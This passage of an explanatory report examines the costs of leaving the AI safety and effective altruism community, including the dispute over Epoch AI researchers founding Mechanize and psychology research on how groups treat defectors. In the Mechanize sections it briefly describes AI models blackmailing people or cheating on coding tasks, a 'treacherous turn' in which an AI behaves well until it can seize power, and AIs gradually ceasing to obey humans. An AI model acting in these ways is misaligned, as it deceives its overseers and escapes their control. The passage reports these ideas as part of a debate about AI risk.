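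The donor and the former believer appear to have left easily, but they seem to have had little to lose. Neither mentions a job, a home or a close circle of friends in the community. Their experience is consistent with Toner's claim about involvement, but it can't show how a well-known safety researcher would fare after publishing the same essay.

### Jobs and grants

People who stop doing safety work generally stop receiving money meant for it. This is a cost of leaving even if funders don't intend it as punishment. A charity that protects rivers, for example, won't keep paying a biologist who has lost interest in rivers.

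A more serious worry is that a funder might punish someone for their views. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and Kemp that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from EA sources, though she and Kemp did not know whether the warning was justified. There appears to be no public case of a funder withdrawing a grant because the recipient had come to doubt that AI was dangerous. Such punishment would be hard to spot, since a funder could simply turn down the person's next application, and applications are turned down for many ordinary reasons.

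In at least one case, a person ran out of funding before leaving, so the lack of money was a reason for the departure rather than a consequence of it. *I'm leaving AI alignment* recounts a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had arranged nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, but no further support followed. The writer still believed in the work, urged readers to stay in the field and reported being treated well.

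### Housing and a place to work

People in Berkeley seem the most likely to lose a home over a change of view. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, from 2022, reports that most senior or heavily involved members there work on AI safety. Many share group houses, and vacancies circulate inside the community. *How to Get Housing in Berkeley* directs newcomers to a Facebook housing board for effective altruists and rationalists, and to a form that a volunteer forwards to house managers. The benefits of living in a shared house can be large. In the discussion under Jen's *The EA case for an EA group house*, one person wrote that their day-to-day happiness and sense of belonging in San Francisco had "increased enormously" after moving into one.

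No one is publicly known to have lost a home because they changed their mind about AI. A LessWrong commenter familiar with these houses could recall only one public story of a house that ended badly. Many others had dissolved early in the pandemic, often over how careful to be, and some had broken up amicably because young single people move a lot. When housemates did fall out, often one of them moved out. Someone tired of arguing about AI could leave the same way, without outsiders hearing the reason. People who drift away from the community more plausibly lose out the next time they move, because they no longer hear about cheap rooms.

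The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), which houses people working on AI safety and similar problems in a former hotel in Blackpool, England, does set a written condition for staying. It asks grantees to pay between nothing and £900 a month, including vegan food. A first stay lasts up to six weeks. Staff can extend it by up to three months at a time, to a maximum of a year, based on a resident's progress, contribution to the community and "continued strategic fit". CEEALAR's director, Attila Ujvari, and his colleagues wrote in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (2025) that living alongside residents also lets staff see how they think and respond to setbacks.

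A CEEALAR resident who stopped caring about catastrophic risk could fail to get an extension, though nobody has reported this happening. The loss would be modest. Paying guests are charged at least £30 a night, so six months of free lodging, the second half of a year's stay, is worth about £5,400. The place would have expired at the end of the year anyway. In November 2025 CEEALAR had about four months of money left, so its residents had more reason to worry about the building closing than about losing their place over a change in their views.

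Offices work in much the same way. FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* invited applications from people working on AI safety and related issues, when most of its roughly 30 members came from four organisations and so got their desks through their jobs. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* covers housing in Berkeley, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners for people who work full-time on AI safety. Both base eligibility on the work people do, so someone who has private doubts but keeps doing that work still qualifies.

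In the clearest case of people losing a workplace over a change of view, it was the host's view that changed. About 500 to 600 people, including guests, used Lightcone's Berkeley offices between August 2021 and March 2023. Habryka was still as worried about AI as ever, but he lost confidence that the movement he was supporting was good for the world, and he and Pace closed the offices to everyone. The members had about eight weeks to find other desks.

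### A sense of purpose

People talk most readily about losing a purpose, perhaps because they can do so without accusing anyone. Toner tells people who feel they are losing something important to let themselves grieve. The Finnish data scientist wrote that she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and become convinced about AI safety, because she would then have an important problem to work on, colleagues she admired and a use for her skills. She was plainly tempted, but she would not adopt a belief for those reasons.

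Some people lose a whole way of life at once. In mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), a former organiser of student giving pledges describes EA as covering career, diet, donations and how one thinks about the world. This person worked on global poverty and knew little about AI, so the interview can't show what losing a belief in AI catastrophe feels like.

That loss also brings some relief. Someone who stops expecting AI to kill everyone she loves has one less terrible thing to think about. The former believer persuaded by Deutsch now expects a richer and safer future, and admits that their former self would have found it boring. The person who left the group chats still feared AI but reported feeling better, with looser shoulders and hands that no longer shook. Habryka said that many people in alignment had told him they thought better after getting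 away from Berkeley or the core of the community, though he didn't know whether their work showed it.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a departure that was worse in one way, because its writer left for lack of money and gave up the work while still believing that others should do it.

### Higher pay, fewer friends

A leaver may also gain money. In about 2024, CEEALAR put the average cost of supporting an independent EA researcher at $5,500 a month, or $66,000 a year, in its appeal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Suppose an AI company offers such a researcher $300,000 a year to help train its next model, an invented but plausible salary for a skilled machine-learning engineer. She would gain $234,000 a year before tax, enough to replace the cheap room, the desk and the free dinners many times over.

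The comparison is less favourable for other people. Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)*, a 2026 advertisement for an entry-level job at the Berkeley research centre, offers $105,000 to $133,000. Someone who left that job to teach in a school would probably take a pay cut and lose her workplace friends. An engineer who joins a company's safety team can often get much of the extra pay that companies offer while still believing in AI risk and working to reduce it. High pay therefore draws people to the companies but doesn't necessarily stop them worrying about AI.

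Two hypothetical people both conclude that AI catastrophe is very unlikely. One lives on a research grant, shares a group house in Berkeley, works at a shared safety office and met nearly all her friends through the house or the office. The other is an engineer at an ordinary software firm. He goes to a monthly meetup and reads LessWrong, but he plays football with people who have never heard of it.

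The engineer can say what he thinks at the next meetup. At worst he loses a pleasant evening once a month and perhaps some respect from the people he sees there. He keeps his salary, his flat and his football team.

The researcher loses nothing by changing her mind until she acts on it. If she stops doing safety work, she gives up her grant and probably her desk at the office, and she will see less of the people who work there. She can keep her room, but she may not enjoy being the only person in the house who thinks the others are wasting their time. If she can train models, a company may pay her several times what she earned before to do work that Elmore would end a friendship over. If her skill is writing policy papers about extinction, she may lose her friends without getting higher pay.

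Toner's advice would have helped the researcher most if she had followed it years earlier, before she had any doubts. Nobody knows how many members live as she does. A partner outside the field, or a few months' savings, would make her position much more like the engineer's.

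## What happened when Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize?

In mid-April 2025, three Epoch AI researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced a start-up called Mechanize that would work towards "the full automation of the economy". Many people in the AI risk community had thought of Epoch as one of their own organisations. The dispute is the best-documented case of its kind because Barnett and his critics argued publicly on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Their comments can't show what people said to the three in private, or whether anyone stopped inviting them to social events.

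### What Epoch was, and who paid for it

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022 and was its associate director from the start. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) called Epoch a nonprofit industry watchdog. Its staff build tests of what AI models can do, and they forecast how AI will affect the economy. People with very different views use the results. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both.

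Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported Epoch. In early 2023 Epoch asked EA Forum readers for donations to help fund it until September 2025, and it still advertised jobs there in December 2024. A reader could reasonably have taken it for a safety organisation. After the announcement, several forum members replied that it had never been one. In their view, Epoch was trying to find out what was happening in AI, and that information is as useful to people who want to speed AI up as to people who want to stop it.

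### What the three had already said

One of Barnett's defenders estimated that he had been arguing against slowing AI down, publicly and in great detail, for at least two and a half years. Barnett doubted the "treacherous turn" scenario, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and then seizes power once it is strong. He also thought that people could check and correct the behaviour of a system slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help train the next one.

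His moral views were further from the community's. He argued that future AIs may well matter morally, and that someone who wants as much well-being as possible, regardless of who has it, has no obvious reason to prefer a human future to one full of thriving machines. He wrote that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, but a smaller loss than many effective altruists assume, because civilisation would go on without humans.

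Forum members mostly treated these posts as contributions to an argument. One thanked Barnett for "holding the pole of these perspectives". Another, who thought the posts did more good than harm, said that one possible reading of them was "a sort of Nazi-style view", but that Barnett probably did not mean it. Someone with access to the EA Survey noted that more people shared his view than he might think. Among respondents who rated AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds, and 29.6% disagreed.

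Besiroglu and Erdil had given their opinions on podcasts. One forum member listened to three of these in a week, two with Epoch staff and one recorded around the launch, and was sure afterward that the founders did not accept the standard arguments for AI risk. The listener thought that by the end of a long discussion between Barnett and Erdil, the two were close to openly mocking people who accepted those arguments.

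None of the three founders seems to have changed his beliefs suddenly, and Barnett continued to call himself an effective altruist after the launch. The main change in April 2025 was in their work, so the case is better evidence of how the community reacts to a change of job than to a change of belief.

### The announcement and the first replies

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems practise. A system attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and software marks the attempt. The mark acts as a reward that teaches the system what to do more often, according to a profile of the company on Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site. The founders started with software development but wanted eventually to automate all work, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. This work counts as capabilities work on any definition.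 The company's website gave the total wages of American workers, about $18 trillion a year, as a guide to the size of the market.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, replied to Besiroglu's post on X by asking how he could do this, and ended with "You are a traitor". Dyos reported the exchange in Fortune within about a week. Another user, who sounded more sad than angry, told Besiroglu that the news seemed to confirm that Epoch's research fed directly into work on the most advanced models, and that they had hoped it would not come from him. Many strangers also ridiculed him. People would have ridiculed a company that hopes to replace every human worker wherever its founders had worked before, so the reaction on X is a poor measure of what the AI risk community thought.

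The first posts on the EA Forum were much milder. One member, worried that Mechanize would raise the odds of catastrophe, had written to the founders to ask for a detailed explanation and suggested an open debate. The same member asked other readers not to attack the three founders personally. Another wondered what was left to debate, since Barnett had been explaining his disagreements on the forum for years. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders well, which one member took as a tacit endorsement.

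### "Sellout and traitor"

Barnett later wrote on the forum that "a prominent member of the EA community" had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" simply for co-founding an AI company. He took this as a sign that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value, one that united much of the community more strongly than its older commitments to evidence, impartiality and animal welfare. (Psychologists use the same word for values that people refuse to trade for money.) He thought the reaction resembled that of a cult.

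Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Elmore's post was unreasonable and that he judged her for it, not Barnett. As far as he could tell, the founders had taken nothing from Epoch's funders beyond skills and reputation, and he saw this as a fair trade between parties whose values partly overlapped. He had no objection to Barnett calling himself an effective altruist if Barnett sincerely believed in what he was doing. He wrote that the movement was about finding good ways to help, "not about doing good my way". Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum member, also thought Barnett had acted reasonably given his own beliefs. He thought Elmore sincerely felt betrayed, but that making such an accusation publicly because of a feeling was socially corrosive.

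Marcus Abramovitch agreed with Nanda and objected only to the word "prominent". He wrote that many in EA treated Elmore's campaign as fringe, and that she often broke the movement's norms of discussion, which usually kept other members from answering her in kind. Abramovitch is not neutral, since Welcome to the Jungle lists him as an investor in Mechanize. Others answered that Elmore had organised EA at Harvard and written one of the forum's most influential posts. Abramovitch replied that by this standard Barnett was prominent too.

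Barnett drew a conclusion about a whole community from one insult, and whether it holds depends on whom Elmore speaks for. The replies suggest that few people would have used the word "traitor", though more shared her feeling. Chris Leong, who became Barnett's most persistent critic in the thread, wrote that Elmore had "just said what a lot of people were feeling". He avoided "traitor" because it turns one action into a permanent trait, but he was comfortable calling the new company "a betrayal of sorts".

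Erich Grunewald looked up "sell-out" and "traitor" in the Oxford English Dictionary. He argued that Barnett was not a sell-out, because a sell-out betrays his principles for advantage and Barnett was acting on his. He also argued that a traitor must be gravely disloyal to something, and Barnett could not be disloyal to a cause he had never accepted. Grunewald was less sure whether Barnett had been disloyal to the community, because some people had assumed that anyone working at Epoch was one of them. Another member asked whether anyone could count as a traitor under such strict definitions. The reply was that Barnett would count if he had once presented himself as a supporter of a pause.

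One critic also objected to Barnett's comparison with a cult, calling it lazy because anyone who disagrees with a group can make it. The critic argued that the disagreement was no longer academic, since Barnett had moved from writing posts to building something. By the critic's analogy, a society can let philosophers argue that existence is bad on the whole and still lock up serial killers. Barnett later conceded that the term "cult-like" had probably inflamed the discussion more than it clarified it. At one point readers had voted his original comment down to minus one, and a member who found his defence unpersuasive asked people to stop downvoting it because he deserved a hearing.

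### Did the founders turn safety money to the opposite use?

Michael Dickens argued that the "traitor" accusation was about Barnett taking AI safety money from people who wanted to slow AI down, then allegedly using the results to speed it up, rather than about starting a company. Leong objected that Epoch's funders had wanted to understand trends in AI, which is different from wanting to slow it, and Dickens corrected that part of his comment.

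Barnett denied the rest, saying that he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that it did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. Leong thought the word "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett replied that he had denied the charge clearly and that nobody had produced any evidence for it.

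Barnett has the stronger case on money and tools, since nobody in the debate identified a grant, dataset or piece of code that had moved from Epoch to Mechanize. His case is weaker on know-how. Besiroglu had spent years at Epoch on testing AI models, and Mechanize sells environments and tests for training them. What he learned at Epoch was very likely of some use at Mechanize, and Nanda's defence allows for this. But every employee takes skills to the next employer. The funders also received the forecasts and data they had paid for, and these did not become less accurate when three of the staff left.

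Dickens eventually shifted most of the blame to Epoch's founders, including Besiroglu. He wrote that they were responsible if Epoch had misled anyone about its purpose, and that he was no longer sure Barnett had behaved badly.

### The argument about a burned commons

Leong's main complaint was about trust, and would hold even if no one had misused a grant. A forecasting group is more accurate if it employs people who disagree about AI, and it learns more if safety researchers can talk to its staff freely. Both arrangements depend on an unwritten understanding that the less worried employees won't use what they hear to profit from a race that the others fear. Leong called Mechanize a "burning of the commons", meaning that three people had used up goodwill that everyone else in the field relied on. Funders would now find it riskier to support a group with mixed views, and Epoch might struggle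 to raise money.

An Epoch employee answered that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". People will use what they learn for whatever they think best, the employee wrote, and the safety community would be worse off if it took forecasts only from committed believers. Leong said he was talking about whom to fund and hire, and had never proposed ignoring good forecasts because of who made them. The two positions are closer than they sound. But a forecaster who knows that funders are screening for future behaviour has a reason to sound more worried than she is, which would make the forecasts less reliable.

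A commenter asked Leong about people who had left OpenAI because they feared its products. If nobody may use what they learn in a job against the interests of those who shared it, these former employees should have kept quiet too. When pressed on what exactly the founders had misused, Leong said that they were "recklessly accelerating AI". That answer turns the complaint about trust into one mostly about the company's effect on the world, which someone who thinks faster AI will save lives has no reason to accept.

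A narrower complaint would be that a Mechanize product used something a safety researcher had told an Epoch analyst in confidence. That would be wrong whatever one thinks about AI, just as it would be wrong for a lawyer to trade on a client's secrets, but nobody has reported such a case.

### Is a cooling-off period normal?

Barnett argued that past funders cannot bind an employee's later opinions, and he called the idea of a permanent obligation absurd. One commenter pointed out that the critics' argument didn't require the obligation to be permanent. Many governments bar departing officials from certain jobs for a limited time, partly because a quick move looks bad even if nothing improper has happened. The commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity called Treehuggers, gains training and a reputation at its expense, and then goes straight to a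 lucrative job at Big Timber. The commenter would call that lawyer something of a traitor and a sellout.

The analogy fits someone who joined as a believer well, but it fits Barnett less well. Barnett is more like a lawyer who published articles in favour of logging before and during her time at Treehuggers, and whose employer kept her on anyway. The commenter came close to accepting this and said they would probably acquit Barnett, but didn't want the acquittal to become a general rule.

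The founders took no break between Epoch and Mechanize. Dyos reported that Barnett had already left Epoch by the time of the announcement, but that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". For several weeks, two people were working at a research group that AI safety supporters had helped fund while publicly committed to a company that many of those supporters thought dangerous. No known rule required them to wait, but a short delay would have done little harm and would have removed the most awkward fact in the case.

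### Would clearer grant terms have settled it?

Barnett said that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid him had no condition about slowing AI. The commenter with the timber analogy thought an obligation could exist without one, since people often owe each other things they never wrote down. One possible lesson is that funders should put such obligations in writing.

The grant could have forbidden staff to use unpublished data or code in a commercial AI product for a year after leaving. If Barnett's account is right, the founders could have signed that and still launched Mechanize when they did. The clause would have addressed Dickens's charge but none of the others. A stricter clause might have barred them from any capabilities work for a year. Mechanize would then have started in about the spring of 2026, and the delay would have done little to reassure people who believe such companies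 endanger the world.

A funder could also have insisted on paying only for staff who wanted AI to slow down. Barnett would presumably have said openly that he didn't, leaving no misunderstanding to argue about later. But Epoch would have lost a well-informed sceptic and become the kind of organisation its employee warned against.

Epoch had raised money in 2023 to cover more than the next two years. Another commenter asked whether it should have offered to return what it had not spent if the organisation's own views, rather than an employee's, had changed since then. A reply asked whether 80,000 Hours, the careers service, owed its donors refunds for deciding to concentrate on AI. Nobody proposed a rule that dealt sensibly with both cases. Clearer terms would have helped with only the smallest part of the dispute, which was about property.

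### Sevilla changes his mind and stays

Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in the forum thread that he had helped to start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and announcing every change took time. He stressed that his staff held a range of views. On X he wrote that on balance he supported faster development of AI. He was not very worried about AIs taking over by force, but he did worry about power becoming concentrated and people gradually losing influence.

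This comes closer than anything the founders did to a plain case of someone in the middle of the field announcing that he has become less afraid. Another forum member replied that "the same thing" seemed to be happening to them.

Readers objected much more to the reason Sevilla gave on X. He said he selfishly cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that it might make a big difference to his older relatives whether explosive growth came in ten years or twenty. One commenter presented this as an admission of selfish support for Mechanize and wrongly suggested that Sevilla might be joining it, then withdrew the comment. Others said they were disappointed, because effective altruists are supposed to count everyone's interests equally. Sevilla answered that he had turned down chances to work at major AI companies because he thought Epoch did more good. He added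 that he was frustrated at being expected to pretend he didn't put the people he loved first.

Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member, doubted that many effective altruists believed in that degree of impartiality. Another commenter thought that if Sevilla had been more frightened of AI, nobody would have complained that he loved his family. That is probably right, since people who campaign against AI often mention their children and few readers accuse them of bias. The complaint about selfishness seems to have really been a disagreement about risk, much like the complaint about trust in Leong's case.

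Sevilla stayed at Epoch. He had to defend his motives to strangers for a few days, but there is no public sign that the admission had any other bad consequences for him.

### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Seven months after the launch, the founders answered their critics at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, because they thought it was the closest thing the AI safety community had to a standard case.

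Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI is like evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to love ice cream. They expect that training a powerful AI to be helpful will likewise produce strange wants that nobody chose, and that the AI will kill everyone as a side effect of satisfying them. Barnett and colleagues reply that the comparison fails because evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

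They also object that the theory makes no testable predictions. If a chatbot behaves badly, that counts as a sign of alien motives, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. By the same logic, they argue, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They say the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as models that blackmail people or cheat on coding tasks, look human rather than alien. They also doubt that engineers will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe, because there are many stages between a harmless system and an unstoppable one. Their example is Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't conquer the world. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

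The demand for predictions about existing systems is fair, and the book's parables are a poor substitute for them. The point about human-like behaviour is weaker than it looks. As one reader said when the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a blackmailer with recognisably human motives and abilities far beyond a human's would still be frightening. Other readers objected that some dangers might appear only in systems more capable than those available to test, so a lack of evidence today could not rule them out.

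Someone other than the founders posted the essay on the forum, saying they liked it, and the discussion was largely about evidence and logic. Half a year after the "traitor" affair, forum members were still willing to debate the founders' ideas on their merits, even though the essay compared a central figure of the community to a theologian.

### Did the views come before the company?

Some critics suspected that the founders had talked themselves into optimism because it was profitable. One LessWrong writer called a 2025 essay by the founders a good example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and find clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. Another replied that the founders had held similar views well before Mechanize existed.

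The critic then cited a 2023 comment in which Barnett described a future where AIs do nearly all the work and people hand over control. The AIs' values slowly drift until they stop listening to humans, and the result is "human disempowerment or extinction". Barnett had called this somewhat likely and very bad, and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. By 2025, the critic said, Barnett seemed to regard much the same future as inevitable and good, and wanted to bring it about sooner.

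Barnett agreed that his views had changed but said the critic was reading too much into one comment. He said the scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he should have distinguished between AIs taking power by force, which he still thought bad, and people handing it over willingly through law and trade, which he thought probably good or at least neutral. He favoured speed because it would bring medical advances that could save billions of lives.

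The 2023 comment doesn't fit this distinction easily. In the middle of its story people willingly give up control, but at the end the AIs start to ignore them, and extinction is one possible result. The comment also specified that this could happen without deception and with almost perfectly aligned AIs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* doesn't really address that danger, because it replies to people who expect alien motives and a sudden seizure of power.

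Barnett was arguing against slowing AI before Mechanize existed, so the company cannot explain why he began. It may have made him more confident, or less interested in the ways he might be wrong. His critic admitted missing most of what Barnett wrote between 2023 and 2025, where a gradual change of mind would show. There is less evidence about Besiroglu and Erdil, whom the exchange barely discusses.

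### Google, and what the founders lost

In August 2026 Google was in talks to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize had about 35 employees (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). On 12 September, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, said the deal was complete. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi had become chief executive of the remaining company, which was expected to continue its other business. The summary mentions the loss of the founding team but names only Besiroglu, and it isn't publicly clear where Barnett and Erdil now work. The final price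 may have differed from the $1.5 billion discussed in the talks.

Earlier in the year Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the existing owners gave up less than 2% of the company in that round. The founders' shares are not public, but even a 10% stake would have been worth about $50 million on paper.

The founders' exit costs are much harder to find. The three chose to leave their jobs at Epoch. Elmore publicly insulted at least two of them, and a national magazine repeated one of the insults. Leong and others trusted them less. They would probably have trouble getting a grant from a safety funder now, though they seem to have little reason to apply for one. If Leong was right that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, the colleagues who stayed bore that cost.

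None of the three has publicly reported losing a friend, a partner or a home over Mechanize, though they may have had such losses and kept them private. Barnett was plainly hurt by the accusation and by how readily others repeated it, but he kept the label he cared about, and several well-regarded members publicly told him he was entitled to it. Besiroglu now works for the same company as Nanda.

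## Why are some departures received more harshly than others?

When Tamay Besiroglu helped found Mechanize, Holly Elmore called him a traitor. A writer who had feared AI for about ten years announced that David Deutsch's philosophy had ended the fear, and readers mainly complained that an AI model had polished the prose. Psychology experiments on how groups treat members who misbehave, quit or change their minds suggest several reasons why one departure might cause much more anger than another. None of the experiments described here studied members of the AI risk community, so they can only suggest what to look for in the public cases.

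### Black sheep

In 1988 the psychologist José Marques and two colleagues asked people in Belgium to judge someone who was likeable, neutral or unlikeable, and who was either Belgian or North African. Participants rated the unlikeable Belgian below the equally unlikeable North African, and the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African. Psychologists call the harsher judgement of a group's own bad members the black sheep effect. Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001), in *Protecting the Ingroup*, explain it as a way for members to defend the group's reputation by treating the offender as not really one of them.

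A follow-up study found the effect only for qualities that helped define the group. If the same holds for AI safety, colleagues would mind far more if a researcher lost interest in catastrophic risk than if she were late for meetings.

Coull and colleagues tested whether people who care more about a group work harder to disown a bad member. They had 63 psychology students read descriptions of four therapists while a tape played facts about Andorra. One of the therapists interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. Students who identified strongly with psychologists rated him more harshly than other students did, and their answers to a quiz about the tape suggested that he had also taken up more of their attention.

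Newer results cast doubt on the basic effect. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* reports six experiments in France and the United States, designed to be large enough to detect it. Overall, participants judged deviant members and deviant outsiders almost identically, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06). Any true effect in those settings is therefore probably tiny.

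Harsh ratings may not lead to harsh treatment. In Rullo, Presaghi and Livi's *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (2015), 52 students played a competitive game in which one player behaved aggressively. They rated an aggressor from their own group worse than one from the other group, but they didn't retaliate more. In two studies of people who broke COVID-19 rules, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter's *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (2026) found no sign that social identity or a greater threat made people judge rule-breakers more harshly.

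It is therefore doubtful that the AI risk community treats its own sceptics worse than it treats sceptics who never belonged. But a person thinking of leaving would find it more useful to compare different ways of leaving.

### Quitting and joining a rival

*How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) compares "deserters", who merely quit a group, with "defectors", who join a competing one. Bromley uses "defector" in almost the opposite sense, for someone who leaves quietly.

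Their first experiment covered only people who switched sides. The researchers told 45 students that their taste in paintings made them "spherical" or "squared" viewers, but assigned the labels at random. Each student then watched a chat room in which four people tried to solve a logic puzzle, until one said he was leaving to work with the other group. Although the students had learned of the groups only minutes earlier, they rated a switcher from their own group lower than one from the other group (3.13 versus 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7).

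In the third experiment, 80 Americans named a group they cared about (a sports team, book club, political party, company or university) and its main rival. They imagined that a member of their group had left a few days before a decisive contest. Participants rated members who stayed about 6 out of 7, members who left without giving a reason 4.73, and members who joined the rival 3.26. The 1.47-point gap between quitting and switching is roughly one standard deviation, which is large for psychology (η² = 0.14). In the second experiment, with Indian participants and invented groups, the gap was 0.75 points (η² = 0.07).

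Participants' dislike of the rival predicted how harshly they judged the leaver, but their liking for their own group did not. This fits the argument over Anthropic. Someone who considers the company a danger to the world should be angrier about a friend's new job there than someone who considers it the least bad of the large AI companies, even if both care equally about AI safety.

In the third experiment, the group that leavers joined didn't welcome them warmly either. When participants imagined someone leaving the rival group to join theirs, they rated that person 4.56, about the same as a rival member who had stayed.

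These numbers come from small samples. After exclusions, the second and third experiments had 75 and 73 participants across four conditions. The scenarios also favoured strong reactions, because nobody could belong to both groups and the contest was about to begin. A researcher at an AI company, by contrast, can still attend safety conferences and post on LessWrong. The evidence also conflicts on who reacts most harshly. Travaglino and colleagues found that attachment to one's own group made no difference, but in *The Roles Of Ingroup Identification, Prior Commitment, And Group Needs*, a dissertation with three experiments, members who identified most with a group reacted worst to people who defected from it.

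### Going back on a moral position

In 15 studies, Tamar Kreps and two colleagues gave participants stories about leaders who changed their position on an issue. They compared reactions to leaders who had first justified their position on moral grounds with reactions to those who had first justified it on practical grounds, such as cost. In a story of the moral kind, a politician might support the death penalty as a matter of justice, then oppose it, still as a matter of justice, because courts can never be certain that a convicted person is guilty.

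Fritz reports in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that, in 11 of 15 studies, participants rated leaders who changed their minds as significantly more hypocritical if their original position was a moral one. Participants rated these leaders as significantly less effective in only five studies, and the leaders lost some support in three of the five studies that measured it. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, says the studies had nearly 6,000 participants in total and calls the effect modest. Participants who agreed with the new position were only slightly more forgiving.

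According to Adams, who reported the research for Kreps's university, people see sticking to a moral view as an obligation in itself. If the leader had changed his mind after a powerful experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants still thought him a hypocrite but gave him credit for courage.

A later study, described in Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy*, found that the more certain people had sounded, the more hypocritical they seemed when they contradicted themselves. The rationalist habit of stating beliefs as probabilities may therefore protect people who change their minds. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% has less to take back than someone who said everyone would die.

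Fritz objects that the participants in such studies knew almost nothing about the leader. People normally judge whether a change of mind is sincere from someone's face, voice and past behaviour, none of which appears in two printed statements. Forum readers can't see a writer's face, but they can look up what he wrote two years ago, as Matthew Barnett's critics did.

### Putting a price on a sacred value

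The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that people refuse to trade a sacred value for money and are offended when anyone even compares the two. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) first asked students from political groups what people should be free to buy and sell. On a 7-point scale, the students' outrage averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food or a house, and 4.48 for things like votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. Libertarians reported little outrage at either kind of trade.

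In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator named Robert. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert chose Johnny at once and 3.43 when he chose him after long thought, although Johnny got the liver either way. In another version, Robert had one liver and two sick boys, and long thought lowered average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. People apparently object to long deliberation when the choice is between a life and money, but prefer it when the choice is between two lives.

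Participants were more willing to condemn Robert than to act against him. They also said whether they would end a friendship with him or want him punished or dismissed. Their answers averaged 4.13, close to the middle of the scale, even when he thought for a long time and then chose the money.

Whether a departure offends a sacred value may depend on who describes the choice. Barnett, given his hopes for medicine, sees lives on both sides of his. A critic could agree with him about every fact of what he did, but think he is risking human extinction for a share of a start-up, and so see lives on one side and money on the other.

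The AI risk community may also be unusually tolerant of such comparisons. Effective altruists routinely ask how many dollars it takes to save a life, a question many people find distasteful. They may be more like the libertarian students Tetlock studied than like his other students in this way.

### Three explanations and what they predict

If people resent *disloyalty*, they should care most about where someone goes after leaving. A researcher who stops fearing AI and becomes a schoolteacher would disappoint her friends, while one who joins an AI company would anger them even if she feared AI as much as before. The anger should come mainly from people who regard the company as an enemy.

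If people react harshly because a departure violates a *sacred value*, a person's reasons for leaving should matter more than where she goes. She could stay in the same job and cause outrage by writing that economic growth justifies a small chance of extinction. If she joined an AI company in the hope of preventing extinction, we should expect most people to forgive her. Coming to believe that the risk is tiny should not offend anyone much, because a person who sees no danger isn't trading anything away.

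A *broken practical understanding* is closer to what Kreps's participants objected to, since they thought leaders owed it to others to keep a commitment. In a small research field, the commitment is often unspoken, like the one Chris Leong accused Mechanize's founders of breaking. If this explanation is right, the anger would depend on what the leaver took and what she had led others to expect. Someone who had always said she disagreed would escape most of it, as would someone who waited a year before changing sides.

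The launch of Mechanize could have provoked anger for all three reasons at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Cases where only one or two of the reasons apply are more useful.

### Four people who changed their views or their jobs

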